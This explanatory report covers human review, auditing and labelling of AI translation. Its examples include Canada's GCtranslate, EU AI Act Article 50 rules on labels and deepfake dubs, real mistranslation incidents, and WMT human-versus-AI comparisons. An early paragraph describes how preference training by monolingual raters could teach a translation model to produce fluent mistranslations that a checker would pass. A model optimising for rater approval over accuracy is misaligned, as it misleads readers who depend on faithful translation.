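All these programs depend on people who can read both languages. They mark the errors that the programs learn from, and their judgement is the standard in every test. Garland and Berger had no error markings for translation from English into Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia with few speakers, and could not make their own because neither knows the language.

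They therefore made an artificial test. They randomly selected 2,000 of the longer passages from WMT's Northern Sámi material and treated half of them as correct. They damaged the other half by changing punctuation, adding or removing random words, and inserting pieces of the English. Then they measured how well different programs could separate the two halves. They also tried a Norwegian language model that seemed to work better with instructions in Norwegian, another language they do not speak. They admit that the test is "nowhere near equivalent" to real data.

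Random damage imitates misleading translations poorly, because a stray word usually breaks the grammar and a program could find it without looking at the English. A better test would reverse the meaning of some sentences and leave the grammar intact, but this takes someone who knows the language. Northern Sámi negates a sentence with a special verb that changes with the subject, so deleting that verb would often leave a visibly broken sentence. Garland and Berger also could not know that the 1,000 "correct" passages were correct.

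Training a translation model without bilingual people is riskier still. Developers often improve a model by asking people which of two outputs they prefer and rewarding the model for producing more like the preferred one. People who could read only the Sámi would tend to choose the version that read better, so a smooth mistranslation would often beat a clumsy but accurate version, and the model would learn to produce more smooth mistranslations. A checking program trained on the same preferences would pass them.

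Developers can instead build a checker for languages in which people can test it, and hope that it works in the others. Garland and Berger also did this. They designed their program with translations from English into Chinese and German, then entered it for all 21 of WMT's language pairs, acknowledging that they were extrapolating. This is reasonable when the language model handles the new language well. If its training data included little of that language, it may miss mistakes, and a second model trained on the same few texts may miss them too. A few hundred real translations marked by one fluent speaker would probably test the checker better than the 2,000 artificial examples.

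## How to spread human review over a large volume of translation

By June 2026, Canadian public servants had translated over 300 million words with GCtranslate, the federal government's own AI tool for English and French, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). Comparing all of that with the source text at 1,000 words an hour would take about 150 people a full year. Meanwhile, Morrison (2026) reports in *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* that the government's Translation Bureau plans to lose 339 employees over five years through retirements and resignations.

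A publisher in this position has to choose which translations a person checks. It can choose by how much harm an error would do, by an automatic score, or at random.

### Sorting by risk

Canada assigns human review mainly by what a text is for. The Office of the Chief Information Officer of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, from May 2026, makes GCtranslate the default tool for routine internal translation. A professional translator must review "high-impact" translations, such as those for the public or for ministers. The notice also strongly recommends reviewing GCtranslate's output in general, but does not specify who should do it.

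According to slides from Public Services and Procurement Canada, errors could have serious consequences in laws, Cabinet documents, contracts, health advisories and anything else for public release. The slides list informal emails, Teams messages, personal notes and the minutes of internal meetings as appropriate uses of AI.

Carmarthenshire County Council's *Machine translation*, guidance for staff of a Welsh local authority, is stricter. Staff may use machine translation to draft informal replies in Welsh, but not for the staff newsletter, minutes (which the Canadian slides allow) or anything that goes outside the council. The council's own translators handle all official and public documents and do not accept machine drafts for proofreading, because these slow them down. This avoids the risk that a plausible draft will mislead a post-editor, but the council can publish only as much as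 its translators can translate.

A list of document types is easy to apply, but it can put a sentence that would be dangerous to mistranslate in the wrong group. A Teams message that tells a colleague which electrical circuit to switch off is informal and internal, but a mistranslation could kill someone. The Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* would handle this message better. Under its approach, a professional should review the translation or translate the text from scratch if an error could damage someone's reputation, misinform people, lead to complaints or legal action, endanger health or safety, or violate language rights.

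Both ways of sorting send reviewers to the texts where errors would do the most harm. But they don't identify which sentences are wrong, so reviewers will spend most of their time reading correct ones.

### Letting software choose

The following example uses invented figures. A publisher has a million translated sentences, of which 2,000 contain a critical error. Its checking software finds 80 percent of these errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good sentences. It therefore flags

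0.80 × 2,000 + 0.05 × 998,000 = 1,600 + 49,900 = 51,500 sentences.

Only about 3 percent of the flagged sentences are actually wrong, because good sentences outnumber bad ones by 499 to 1 and even a low rate of false alarms produces far more false flags than correct ones. If reviewers read all 51,500 flagged sentences and correct 80 percent of the critical errors they see, they fix 1,280 and leave 720 uncorrected. The table compares this with other ways of choosing which sentences to review.

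| Sentences that people review | Number reviewed | Critical errors among them | Errors fixed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 51,500 | 103 | 82 | 1,918 |
| Flagged by the software | 51,500 | 1,600 | 1,280 | 720 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 |

For the same amount of work, reviewers fix almost 16 times as many errors with the software as without it. Reviewing everything would fix only 320 more errors and take 19 times as long.

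The 720 remaining errors have two causes. The software passed 400 of them, and the reviewers overlooked the other 320. After review, the flagged sentences therefore still contain about 6 errors per 1,000, compared with 0.4 per 1,000 in the sentences that nobody read. A publisher that can afford another 51,500 reviews should have a second person read the flagged sentences again. If the second reviewer also catches 80 percent, this fixes another 256 errors, while the same effort spent on sentences the software passed would fix about 17. (The real gain would be smaller, because some errors are hard for everyone.)

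The example may overestimate how many errors reviewers catch. They see about 31 false alarms for every real error, and people who keep finding nothing wrong may start to skim. If they corrected only 60 percent of the errors they saw, 1,040 would remain. A stricter cut-off could help. If it flagged only 1 percent of the good sentences and 60 percent of the bad ones, reviewers would read 11,180 sentences and, at their original 80 percent success rate, fix 960 errors. Going back to the looser cut-off would fix 320 more, but each would require 126 extra reviews.

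An automatic score does not measure harm, so a publisher may want people to review the texts where errors could do the most harm, whatever their scores. Suppose 20,000 of the million sentences are medical instructions, and they contain 40 errors, the usual rate. If the software chooses which sentences to review, reviewers would fix about 26 of those errors. If they read every medical sentence, they would fix 32, but the additional six or so would take almost 19,000 extra reviews. That may be worth the money for chemotherapy instructions but is probably a waste for a page about hospital parking.

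### What a random audit can show

A random sample fixes few errors, but it shows how many there are, including kinds that nobody thought to look for. If a share *p* of sentences contains a critical error, the chance that a random sample of *n* sentences contains none is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1 in 1,000 translated sentences contains a critical error, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 3,000 is 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05. Auditors who find no critical error in 3,000 sentences can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. At 20 words a sentence and 1,000 words an hour, the check takes about 60 hours. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would have to check about 30,000 sentences and find no critical error, which would take about 600 hours.

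These figures assume that auditors never miss an error. If they miss a fifth, they need to check 3,000 / 0.8 = 3,750 sentences to support the same claim. If they catch only 44 percent, as the editors without highlights did in QE4PE, they need to check about 6,800.

A publisher can meet the target and still fail to prove it. In the example, the software and the reviewers cut the errors to 720 in a million, which is below 1 in 1,000. But a sample of 3,000 would be error-free only about 12 percent of the time. With one error in the sample, the auditors could claim only that the rate is below about 1.6 in 1,000. If the publisher kept drawing new samples, it would have a better than even chance of getting an error-free one within six attempts, without having improved the translation.

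One overall error rate can also hide poor translation in a single language. If the 3,000 sentences are spread equally over 20 languages, each language has only 150, and a clean result on 150 sentences can only support a claim of about 1 in 50. Supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 for every language would take 60,000 sentences. Auditors should also draw sentences from many documents. Errors tend to cluster within documents, so 3,000 sentences from a few documents are weaker evidence than 3,000 from across the website.

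Automatic scores can reduce the amount of human scoring some audits need. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) studied how to compare the average quality of two translation systems when people can score only a small sample. Their method, prediction-powered evaluation, calculates the average difference between the systems' automatic scores on a large set of texts, then corrects it using the small sample, where human scores show how far off the automatic ones are.

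Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of WMT translations, each time drawing 20 to 200 texts with human scores and 800 with only automatic ones. When they relied on the language-model judge GEMBA alone, the 95 percent confidence intervals were narrow but contained the true difference only about 30 percent of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were narrower than those based on human scores alone.

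The method reduces human work by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the human and automatic score differences. With a correlation of 0.6, people could score 36 percent fewer texts for the same precision. But the method would help little in counting rare critical errors. In the example with a million sentences, nearly all the software's flags are false alarms, so their correlation with the real errors is only about 0.15 and the reduction would be about 2 percent.

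A publisher whose reviewers already read every flagged sentence can instead audit a sample of the sentences that the software passed. The team that translated benchmarks into Indian languages audited 20 percent of the items that passed. In the example, about 1 in 2,400 passed sentences is wrong, so a sample of 3,000 would contain one or two errors on average. A second sample, from sentences that people have reviewed, would show how many errors the reviewers miss.

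The international standard ISO 5060, *Translation services* (2024), covers this kind of evaluation for human translation, post-edited machine translation and raw machine output. Its scoring is similar to MQM's, so a hospital would also need to report its critical errors separately.

Using the same method to check human and machine translations lets the hospital compare the results. If an audit finds one critical error per 2,000 sentences in the AI translations, the hospital needs to know whether its older human translations were any better. An article on FedScoop, a news site about US government technology, argues that performance standards should depend on what a translation is for, whether people or machines produce it.

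In its notice, Canada promises close monitoring of GCtranslate's performance and a reassessment within two years. But departments only have to confirm that they have adopted the tool, not report an error rate. In November 2026, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* reported many errors in the tool's first six months. These errors are a reason to investigate, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many sentences people checked.

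### Harmless texts that become dangerous

Sorting by risk depends on recognising risky texts in advance. In a gardening video, the presenter may say, "You can't eat these berries." If the AI dub loses the negation, viewers will hear that they can eat them. Sorting by topic would have put this video in the lowest-risk group. A mistranslation can also create a danger that the source never contained. When a comedian posts "I killed last night" after a good show, a literal translation may read like a confession to murder.

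Software could assess, for every sentence, what would happen if a negation, number or name were wrong. This would flag the sentence about the berries. To flag the comedian's post, the software would also have to compare the translation with the source. If the source is about comedy and the translation is about a crime, a person should read both. As with other checks, the model that compares them should not be the one that translated the post.

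Some dangerous mistakes will still end up in the lowest-risk group, so a publisher should audit every group, including the one it considers harmless. If auditors keep finding dangerous errors in gardening videos, the publisher has sorted those videos wrongly and can move them to a higher-risk group. The missed mistakes are a weaker reason to review everything, which no platform has the staff to do.

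Platforms can also sort translations again after publication, once they know how many people are watching. A post with 50 views may not justify human review, but if it reaches 10,000, the platform could have its translation reviewed before it spreads further. This would not protect people who watched before the review.

### Reports from bilingual readers

Bilingual readers can catch errors that the software and the reviewers missed, if they can see the source and easily report a problem in the language they are reading. A link beside each paragraph could show the English, let the reader mark the wrong words, and send both versions to someone who can compare them. If a message said only "bad translation", the hospital's English-speaking staff would not know what was wrong.

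Reader reports work best for popular texts. Suppose one reader in 1,000 would notice a particular error and report it. If 10,000 people read the page, the hospital will almost certainly hear about the error, but on average about 1,000 people will have read it by then. If only 200 people read the page, there is an 82 percent chance that nobody will report it. A page may therefore have no complaints because it is correct or because few bilingual people read it.

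The hospital should expect false reports too, since readers often find correct wording odd, as Popović's experiment showed. It should still accept reports from people who don't know English. A patient who writes, "My doctor told me never to stop these tablets, but the leaflet says to stop," has found the error without reading the source. The hospital needs a bilingual person who can answer such reports quickly, and it should withdraw the reported sentence until then if a mistake could hurt someone.

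### Correcting a published translation

Once the hospital knows the tablet sentence is wrong, it can replace the file on its website in minutes. But patients may still have the old leaflet at home, and other clinics may have copied it. The hospital has to tell the patients who received it, in plain Spanish, that the instruction to stop taking the tablets was a mistake. If it changes the website without a notice, someone who read the old version has no reason to look again.

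The hospital then has to find out where else the same mistake appears. Many translators use translation memory, which stores earlier translations for reuse. If the faulty sentence is in the memory, it will appear in the next leaflet too. The hospital should keep a record of which system translated each text, when, and who reviewed it, so that it can search every text from the same system for other instructions with a lost negation. It also has to protect the corrected sentence, because retranslating the whole leaflet after a small update may bring the error back.

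The final draft of ISO 5060, *Translation services* (2023), defines corrective action as removing the cause of an error, which involves investigating what went wrong and how to prevent a repeat. The standard does not cover how to do this, so a publisher that follows it still needs its own procedure for withdrawing a translation and warning people who have read it.

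## Labels on AI translation: the rules and their effect

Suppose the hospital prints "Translated by AI" at the top of its Spanish leaflet. Patients would learn that software translated it, which they could not have told from the text. They still wouldn't know that the sentence about the tablets is wrong, whether anyone had checked it against the English, or whom to ask.

### What a label can say

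A label can carry several kinds of information, and each lets the patient do something different.

| Subject | Possible wording on the leaflet | What a patient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | "A computer translated this leaflet." | Take more care with doses and instructions |
| Review | "A pharmacist who reads both languages compared every dose with the English." | Judge how much checking the text has had |
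| Source | "The English original is on the back." | Show both versions to a bilingual relative |
| Doubtful passages | "We are not sure about the marked sentences." | Ask about those sentences before acting on them |
| Responsibility | "If this differs from what your doctor told you, ring this number." | Get an answer, and report the error |

Current labels disclose little more than that AI made the translation or dub. YouTube marks its dubs "auto-dubbed", and Meta writes "Translated with Meta AI". The "AI beta" tag on Prime Video's anime dubs was vaguer because it didn't specify whether AI had translated the script, voiced it or both.

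The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore (2026) labels its English articles "Translated by AI" and points to the Italian version, so readers who know Italian can compare the two. Readers can't tell from the label whether an editor read the English before it went online.

### The EU's rules for translated text

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has governed labels on AI translation since 2 August 2026. It gives separate duties to "providers", who supply AI systems, and "deployers", who use them professionally. If an Irish hospital uses translation software, the company that supplies the software is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

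Providers must mark AI output in a way that other software can detect, for example with a hidden watermark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt "AI-generated translations of text". They group translation with spellchecking and format conversion as work that does not substantially change the material or its meaning. Summaries and paraphrases need a mark, so a tool that translates and shortens a leaflet probably has to mark the result.

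The exemption suits a correct translation better than a wrong one. The guidelines' general test is whether a change affects the meaning, and "Deje de tomar los comprimidos" reverses the meaning of the English. But a provider can't mark only its mistranslations, because it doesn't know which ones they are, so the exemption presumably covers correct and wrong translations alike. Patients would never have seen the mark anyway, but a browser or search engine could have used it to warn readers about a translated page.

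The guidelines also exempt automatic translation tools from the rule that a chatbot must tell people they are dealing with AI, since a tenant who opens a translation app already knows that.

The hospital's own duty, as a deployer, is to visibly label text that AI generated or manipulated if it publishes the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, which includes public health. This covers a leaflet on the hospital's website but not a letter to one patient, because the letter isn't published. The label must be easy to notice and understand, and readers must see it no later than the text itself, so a line in the terms of use is not enough.

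### Does a translation count as AI-generated text?

Neither Article 50 nor the guidelines settle whether an AI translation can need a label, but the guidelines suggest that it can. The European Commission's examples of texts that need no label include an article that a person wrote and AI helped to translate, provided that somebody has reviewed the translation. This example would be unnecessary if translations never needed a label.

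The structure of Article 50 (reprinted in Italian in Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026) supports the same reading. The provider's duty to mark has an exception for changes that leave the meaning largely intact, but the deployer's duty to label does not. Under the guidelines, any substantive use of AI after an editor has approved a text also cancels the benefit of that approval. If the hospital's doctors approve the English leaflet and software then translates it, their approval probably doesn't cover the Spanish version.

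A hospital that wanted to avoid the label could plausibly argue that the Commission treats translation as a minor change for marking purposes, and that a minor change is neither "manipulation" nor "substantive". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. Until it does, the hospital would be safer labelling an unreviewed translation, which takes almost no effort.

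### Human review instead of a label

The hospital can leave the label off if either a person has reviewed the text or an editor has controlled it, and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's standard, reviewers must have relevant knowledge of the subject and examine the substance of the text, which includes checking facts at a minimum. Spelling checks, automated review and quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content don't count. A leaflet checked only by software would therefore still need its label, even if the software finds more errors than a tired post-editor.

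For translation, though, the definition is incomplete. It requires knowledge of the subject but leaves out knowledge of both languages and comparison with the source. A Spanish-speaking pharmacist could read the Spanish leaflet closely and approve its advice as medically plausible without opening the English. This might satisfy the guidelines and would catch some errors, but the pharmacist could miss the reversed tablet sentence because it would be sound advice for some medicines.

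Even a bilingual review leaves some errors behind, and a leaflet that contains one could lawfully go out with no label at all.

The condition about responsibility is useful to patients because it gives them somewhere to complain. The name and contact details of the responsible person, office or organisation should be public and easy to find, though the guidelines accept a website's legal pages, where few patients will look. A publisher can leave the label off a reviewed leaflet only if it provides these details, but it can meet the labelling duty for an unreviewed one without naming anybody.

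### When a dub counts as a deepfake

The exemption from hidden marks covers translations of text but doesn't clearly cover dubbing. Under the guidelines, realistic speech in a specific person's voice needs a mark, so if the hospital's dubbing software clones the nurse's voice, the software's provider has to mark the Spanish track.

Companies that sign the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) will normally mark audio and video that AI has produced or altered with both digitally signed metadata, stored in the file, and a watermark that people can't hear or see. If somebody strips out the metadata, the watermark should still show that AI was used, but it can't show whether the translation is accurate.

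Viewers don't see these marks, so a separate rule requires deployers to label deepfakes. A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, things or events and would falsely seem authentic or truthful. The guidelines' sections on marking and deepfakes don't mention dubbing, so the hospital has to apply the general test.

A lip-synced dub in the nurse's cloned voice seems to meet the definition of a deepfake. She exists, the voice resembles hers, and patients could easily believe that she recorded the advice in Spanish. The dub can meet the definition even if the hospital doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The hospital also has to consider who is likely to watch, including older people and others who know little about AI and may be easier to mislead. The European Commission's examples of deepfakes include a similar case, in which audio clones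 the voices of a podcast's regular presenters discussing the news.

The hospital could reply that viewers know foreign videos are dubbed and do not take the voice for the speaker's own. This argument is convincing when a stock voice plays over the original English, but much weaker when the voice is the speaker's and her lips match. It is somewhere in between when a stock voice completely replaces the English. That voice may not belong to a real person, but the guidelines also cover realistic people who could plausibly exist, and some viewers might think they are hearing a human dubbing actor.

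The guidelines are less strict about fiction. They do not count AI voices for fictional characters in audiobooks, games or animation as deepfakes if nobody is deceived about who is speaking. Prime Video's anime dubs might well have qualified, although the end credits, which listed the human cast, would have weakened the case for exempting them. If a film contains a deepfake, such as a digital copy of a real actor, the distributor must still disclose it, but in a way that doesn't spoil the film.

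Human review removes the duty to label a text, but not the duty to label a deepfake. The hospital could pay two revisers to compare every Spanish sentence in the nurse's video with her English, and it would still have to tell viewers that AI had made the voice. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent impersonation, but it means the label on a dub gives viewers no information about the quality of the translation.

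The table applies these rules to cases from the hospital and elsewhere. Where it says "probably" or "unclear", the guidelines give no direct answer.

| Case | Must somebody add a visible label? |
|---|---|
| Unreviewed translation of a leaflet on the hospital's public website | Probably |
| The same leaflet after proper human review, with a responsible publisher | No |
| Translated letter to one patient | No, because it is not published |
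| Machine-translated fantasy novel | No, because it does not inform the public on a matter of public interest |
| Dub in the nurse's cloned voice, reviewed or not | Probably |
| Dub in a realistic stock voice | Unclear |
| Cloned-voice dub that a private person posts for fun | No, though the software's provider must mark the audio |

### Who has to add the label

It can be hard to say who the deployer is on a platform. The European Commission defines deployers by their authority over whether and how to use an AI system. A service that only hosts or transmits other people's content is not a deployer.

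A clinic that turns on Meta's translation for its reels appears to be the deployer, and Meta the provider. The clinic can rely on the platform's labelling tool if the label is clear enough. On YouTube, where dubbing is on by default, it seems odd to hold a clinic responsible for a dub it never decided to publish. YouTube might count as the deployer instead, but the guidelines don't cover this case.

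Creators who regularly earn money from their videos have a duty to label, because the guidelines treat this as professional activity, but those who post purely for personal reasons do not. Viewers may be unable to tell the two groups apart, so they can't know whether a missing label means the voice is real.

### Dates and fines

The rules don't cover every translation already online. According to the European Commission, the hospital doesn't have to label a text it translated and published before 2 August 2026, but it does have to label one it translated in July and published in September. Providers of systems that were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. That deadline has passed, so all the duties described here are in force.

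According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though they may be lower for smaller companies to keep them proportionate. Anyone may complain to the authorities. But Article 50 penalises a missing label or mark, not a wrong translation. If a hospital's AI translation wrongly tells patients to stop taking their tablets, the hospital has still complied with Article 50 as long as the text is clearly labelled "Translated by AI". A patient harmed by the error would have to rely on other laws.

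### The EU icons

The code of practice came out on 10 June 2026. It is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate, so companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. It includes three icons, one for fully AI-generated content, one for human work that AI has partly modified, and a basic one for any AI involvement, to which publishers can add their own text.

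None of the three is specific to translation, and a translated leaflet doesn't fit the first two well. Software has replaced every word, which suggests "fully generated", but the translation is meant to convey what a doctor wrote. The hospital could avoid the problem by using the basic icon with its own wording, such as "Translated from English with". The icons page that Certifico reproduces gives a closer example for dubs, a deepfake video with the text "voices generated with" in front of the basic icon.

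In user tests of the icons, adding a text label to the basic icon improved results on every measure. A patient who sees only a symbol may not know what it refers to, so a plain line of Spanish is surely better.

The guidelines' recommendations on the label's language can conflict. The label should be easy for the audience to understand, but when the audience includes children, it should also be in an official language of the country where the service operates. For an Arabic leaflet in Germany, that would mean a German label, which a newly arrived family might be unable to read. A label in both languages would satisfy both recommendations.

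Publishers may also add more information in what the code calls a second layer, which opens when the reader selects the icon. The hospital could put the English original there, with the reviewer's name and the date of the review. Article 50 doesn't require any of this.

Signatories who publish AI content also commit to reviewing credible reports of mislabelled content and correcting it without undue delay, according to the law firm Philip Lee. This commitment covers missing or incorrect labels but not translation errors, so the hospital needs its own procedure for when a patient reports that the leaflet reverses the doctor's advice.

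### What labels do to readers

There is little direct evidence on translation labels. The most relevant finding, cited by Carpuat and colleagues, is that people rate identical translations differently depending on whether the label names a machine or a human. Novel readers in the study by Ferstler and colleagues likewise tended to prefer whichever version they believed was a human translation. The tests of the EU icons concern AI content in general, not translation specifically.

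These findings show that a label can change what readers think of a translation. To help a patient, though, it would have to make them more suspicious of the wrong sentence than of the right ones. The museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues gives little reason to expect this. The researchers asked visitors to judge each translation, a stronger prompt than a label, and even that did not help those who knew no Spanish pick out the faulty ones.

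Researchers could test the effect of labels by giving Spanish-speaking patients translated leaflets, some correct and some with a reversed instruction, and putting an AI label on half of each kind. They would then count how many patients said they would follow each instruction, ignore it or ask someone first. If the label made patients equally wary of both kinds, it would have lowered their trust without helping them tell correct instructions from reversed ones.

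A label that makes readers equally wary of every translation can do harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 patients each read a different labelled leaflet and 20 of the leaflets contain a dangerous error. If the label leads a tenth of patients to ignore what they read, it protects 2 of the 20 with a dangerous leaflet but leads 98 others to ignore correct advice. Some of those 98 will have read "Do not stop taking the tablets" and may stop, just as they might have if the leaflet had mistakenly told them to.

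If the same patients ring the ward instead, two of them find out about a dangerous error and 98 hear that their leaflet is right. The unnecessary calls take up staff time but hurt nobody, and the hospital can correct the two bad leaflets before other patients read them. The other 18 errors remain, so the label does not replace a reviser, but a label with a phone number seems clearly better than one that only warns.

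The strongest defense of a label that warns about every sentence equally is that readers don't have to find the error themselves if the label shows that checking is worthwhile and makes it easy. A tenant who learns from a label that software translated a landlord's letter can ask a bilingual friend to check when the rent is due. Without the label, the tenant might assume that the landlord had hired a translator and see no reason to ask.

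The reply depends on the tenant having such a friend or the publisher having someone who can answer. A link to the original mainly helps people who know both languages well. Labels can also become less effective with repetition. A person who sees "Translated with Meta AI" on dozens of videos a day, nearly all of them harmless, will probably have stopped noticing it by the time they watch one with medical advice.

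### What a missing label suggests

If some translations carry a label, readers may assume that the others are safe. The EU's exemption gives them some reason to think so, since an unlabelled translation about public health should have had a competent human review. In the earlier post-editing example, review lowered the number of dangerous leaflets from 20 in 1,000 to seven or eight. Patients would therefore be right to trust an unlabelled leaflet somewhat more, though it could still be dangerous.

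In practice, patients can't be very confident even of that conclusion. The leaflet may date from before August 2026, or the hospital may have decided that translations don't count. The hospital may also have accepted a review that didn't include checking the English original. The leaflet would have no label in any of these cases, nor would it have one if a professional had translated it from scratch.

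A statement of what review was done would be more informative. For example, a leaflet could say "Maria López, medical translator, compared this leaflet with the English in November 2026". The patient would then know what happened, and López would have a reason to be careful. This statement is also easier to disprove than "reviewed by a human", so a hospital is less likely to print it if it isn't true.

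The rule's main benefit may come from its effect on publishers. A hospital that doesn't want "Translated by AI" on its cancer leaflets can avoid the label by paying for a proper review, which gives patients a better translation without requiring them to understand a label. The incentive is weaker for a publisher that doesn't mind the label or expects nobody to check how thorough its review was. There is no such incentive for cloned dubs, which must keep the label however much the hospital spends on revision.

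### A more useful label for the leaflet

The hospital could write, in Spanish: "A computer translated this leaflet from English. Nobody has checked the translation. Before you stop a medicine or change a dose, ring this number." It could print the last sentence both on the cover and beside the instructions about the tablets, since patients may turn straight to the part they need. The person who answers the phone must be able to read both the English and Spanish versions.

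Such a frank label might embarrass the hospital into having the leaflet checked. The hospital knows which instructions could hurt someone, and revising a 500-word leaflet takes about half an hour. If the hospital only prints the warning, each patient has to do the checking, including those too ill or too shy to telephone.

The notice should appear at the start of the nurse's video and again when she talks about doses, because people often skip to the part they want. The guidelines likewise call for later notices when viewers may miss the beginning. The hospital should embed the notice in the picture, because a notice that appears only in the platform's menus will be lost when a patient's daughter downloads the clip and sends it to her family.

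## Harm in health care, law and public services, and the alternatives to AI translation

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. He had shared a photo of himself beside a bulldozer at work, with an Arabic caption that meant roughly "Good morning." Facebook's software translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them" and into English as "hurt them". Police questioned him for several hours and released him once the mistake was discovered. Facebook apologised. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a post on a professional interpreter's blog, retells the case from press reports of the time.

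According to those reports, no Arabic-speaking officer read the caption before the arrest. Someone who read Arabic could have cleared the man in a few seconds. Context often helps readers notice a mistranslation, but here it made the false meaning more believable, because attackers had used bulldozers before. A second translation would not have helped much, because the Hebrew and the English were both threats, and an officer who compared them might have become more certain that the caption was one.

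### Consent to a police search

The blog also describes two American cases in which police officers used Google Translate to ask drivers for permission to search. Courts suppressed the evidence in both.

In September 2017, a Kansas trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English, and used Google Translate to ask for permission to search his car. The software translated "Can I search the car?" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" Cruz-Zamora agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. When someone later put the Spanish back through Google Translate, it returned "Can I find the car?" The trooper might have noticed the error if he had tried this at the roadside. In June 2018, a federal court ruled that Cruz-Zamora had not given sufficiently clear and voluntary consent.

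Cruz-Zamora may well have guessed what the trooper wanted, since the car was in front of them both. But a guess is not enough when the law requires that a person understood a request before giving up a right.

In the second case, from December 2018, a Pennsylvania trooper and a Spanish-speaking driver, Vismani Canales Carmenates, passed a phone back and forth. The software left some of the driver's long answers untranslated and turned part of another into "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". Any English speaker could see the error, but the trooper continued and obtained what he took to be consent. He had professionally translated Spanish consent forms in his vehicle and didn't use them. In December 2021, an appeals court upheld the suppression of the evidence.

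Those forms are a good example of the "preventative" translation that Federici recommended for hospitals. Police know they will ask drivers for consent, so they can pay for one careful translation and use it for years. The case also shows that even obvious errors may not stop a person determined to finish the conversation.

Both cases involved software that is now eight or nine years old. A current language model would probably choose "registrar", the usual Spanish verb for a police search, and would be much less likely to produce the bear. But an officer who has used such a model for months without trouble would have less reason to doubt it when it gets a question wrong.

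### A broadcaster's subtitles and a government's translation tool

In February 2025, Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, ended an AI subtitle service that relied on Google Translate after a translation error. According to rpstranslations, the error concerned the name of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan governs but China claims and calls Diaoyu. Because both names refer to the same place, a program that checks for changes of meaning might not flag a translation that swapped them, but viewers could still conclude that the broadcaster was taking a side. This kind of error is easy to anticipate. A broadcaster can list the few hundred names that matter most and fix how the software must translate each one, though it can't do this for every sentence that contains a "not".

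Canada's experience with GCtranslate is harder to judge. Public Services and Procurement Canada tested the tool in seven departments and agencies before offering it across the government. According to Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026), an announcement to staff, GCtranslate was trained only on the Translation Bureau's material and uses official terminology, but may still make mistakes. The many errors that MobileSyrup reported in November therefore came from a tool trained on unusually good material and working in one of the world's best-resourced language pairs.

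Whether GCtranslate has made things worse depends on what public servants were using before. The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* describes soaring use of free translation tools in the government, and says some departments had built their own tools, such as Justice Canada's JUSTra. One of its examples of bad translation is a road sign telling cyclists to ride in single file. The French version said "un seul fichier", which means a single file of documents. French-speaking cyclists would have found the sign ridiculous, but many could have worked out the meaning from the English.

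If the government withdrew GCtranslate, many employees would probably go back to free websites instead of waiting for a translator, and they might paste in confidential text. GCtranslate can handle documents up to Protected B, a Canadian security level for sensitive information. Professional translators are also becoming less available. The Translation Bureau says it is cutting staff to remain financially viable, while Morrison reports that a federal union accuses the government of hypocrisy for making these cuts while defending French-language standards in trade talks with the United States.

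None of these stories gives an error rate. They became known because the consequences were public or because somebody had a reason to check the original. A patient who stops taking tablets because of a badly translated leaflet may become ill without learning why. Successful translations leave even less trace, because nobody reports them.

### Human translators against the best systems

A hospital deciding whether AI translation is good enough also needs to know how good the human alternative is. The broadest comparison comes from WMT's 2025 contest, in which professional annotators marked errors in human and machine translations and scored each passage from 0 to 100. The table shows the average scores Kocmi and colleagues published for the 13 language pairs that had a human translation and used this scale.

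| Translation | Human translators | Best AI system | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | −4.3 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | −3.4 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | −1.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | +0.2 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | +2.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | +2.8 |
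| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | +3.0 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | +4.2 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | +5.5 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | +6.3 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | +7.9 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | +12.9 |

Two more language pairs were scored with MQM penalties. Human translators did better from Japanese to Chinese, and from English to Korean they were statistically tied with two AI systems. Across all 15 pairs, the best system beat the human translators in nine, tied in one and lost in five.

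Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, was the best system in most language pairs in 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human translations reached the top group in seven of 11 pairs in 2024. In 2025 they did so in only six of 15. The languages and texts changed between the two contests, so this is only rough evidence of a trend.

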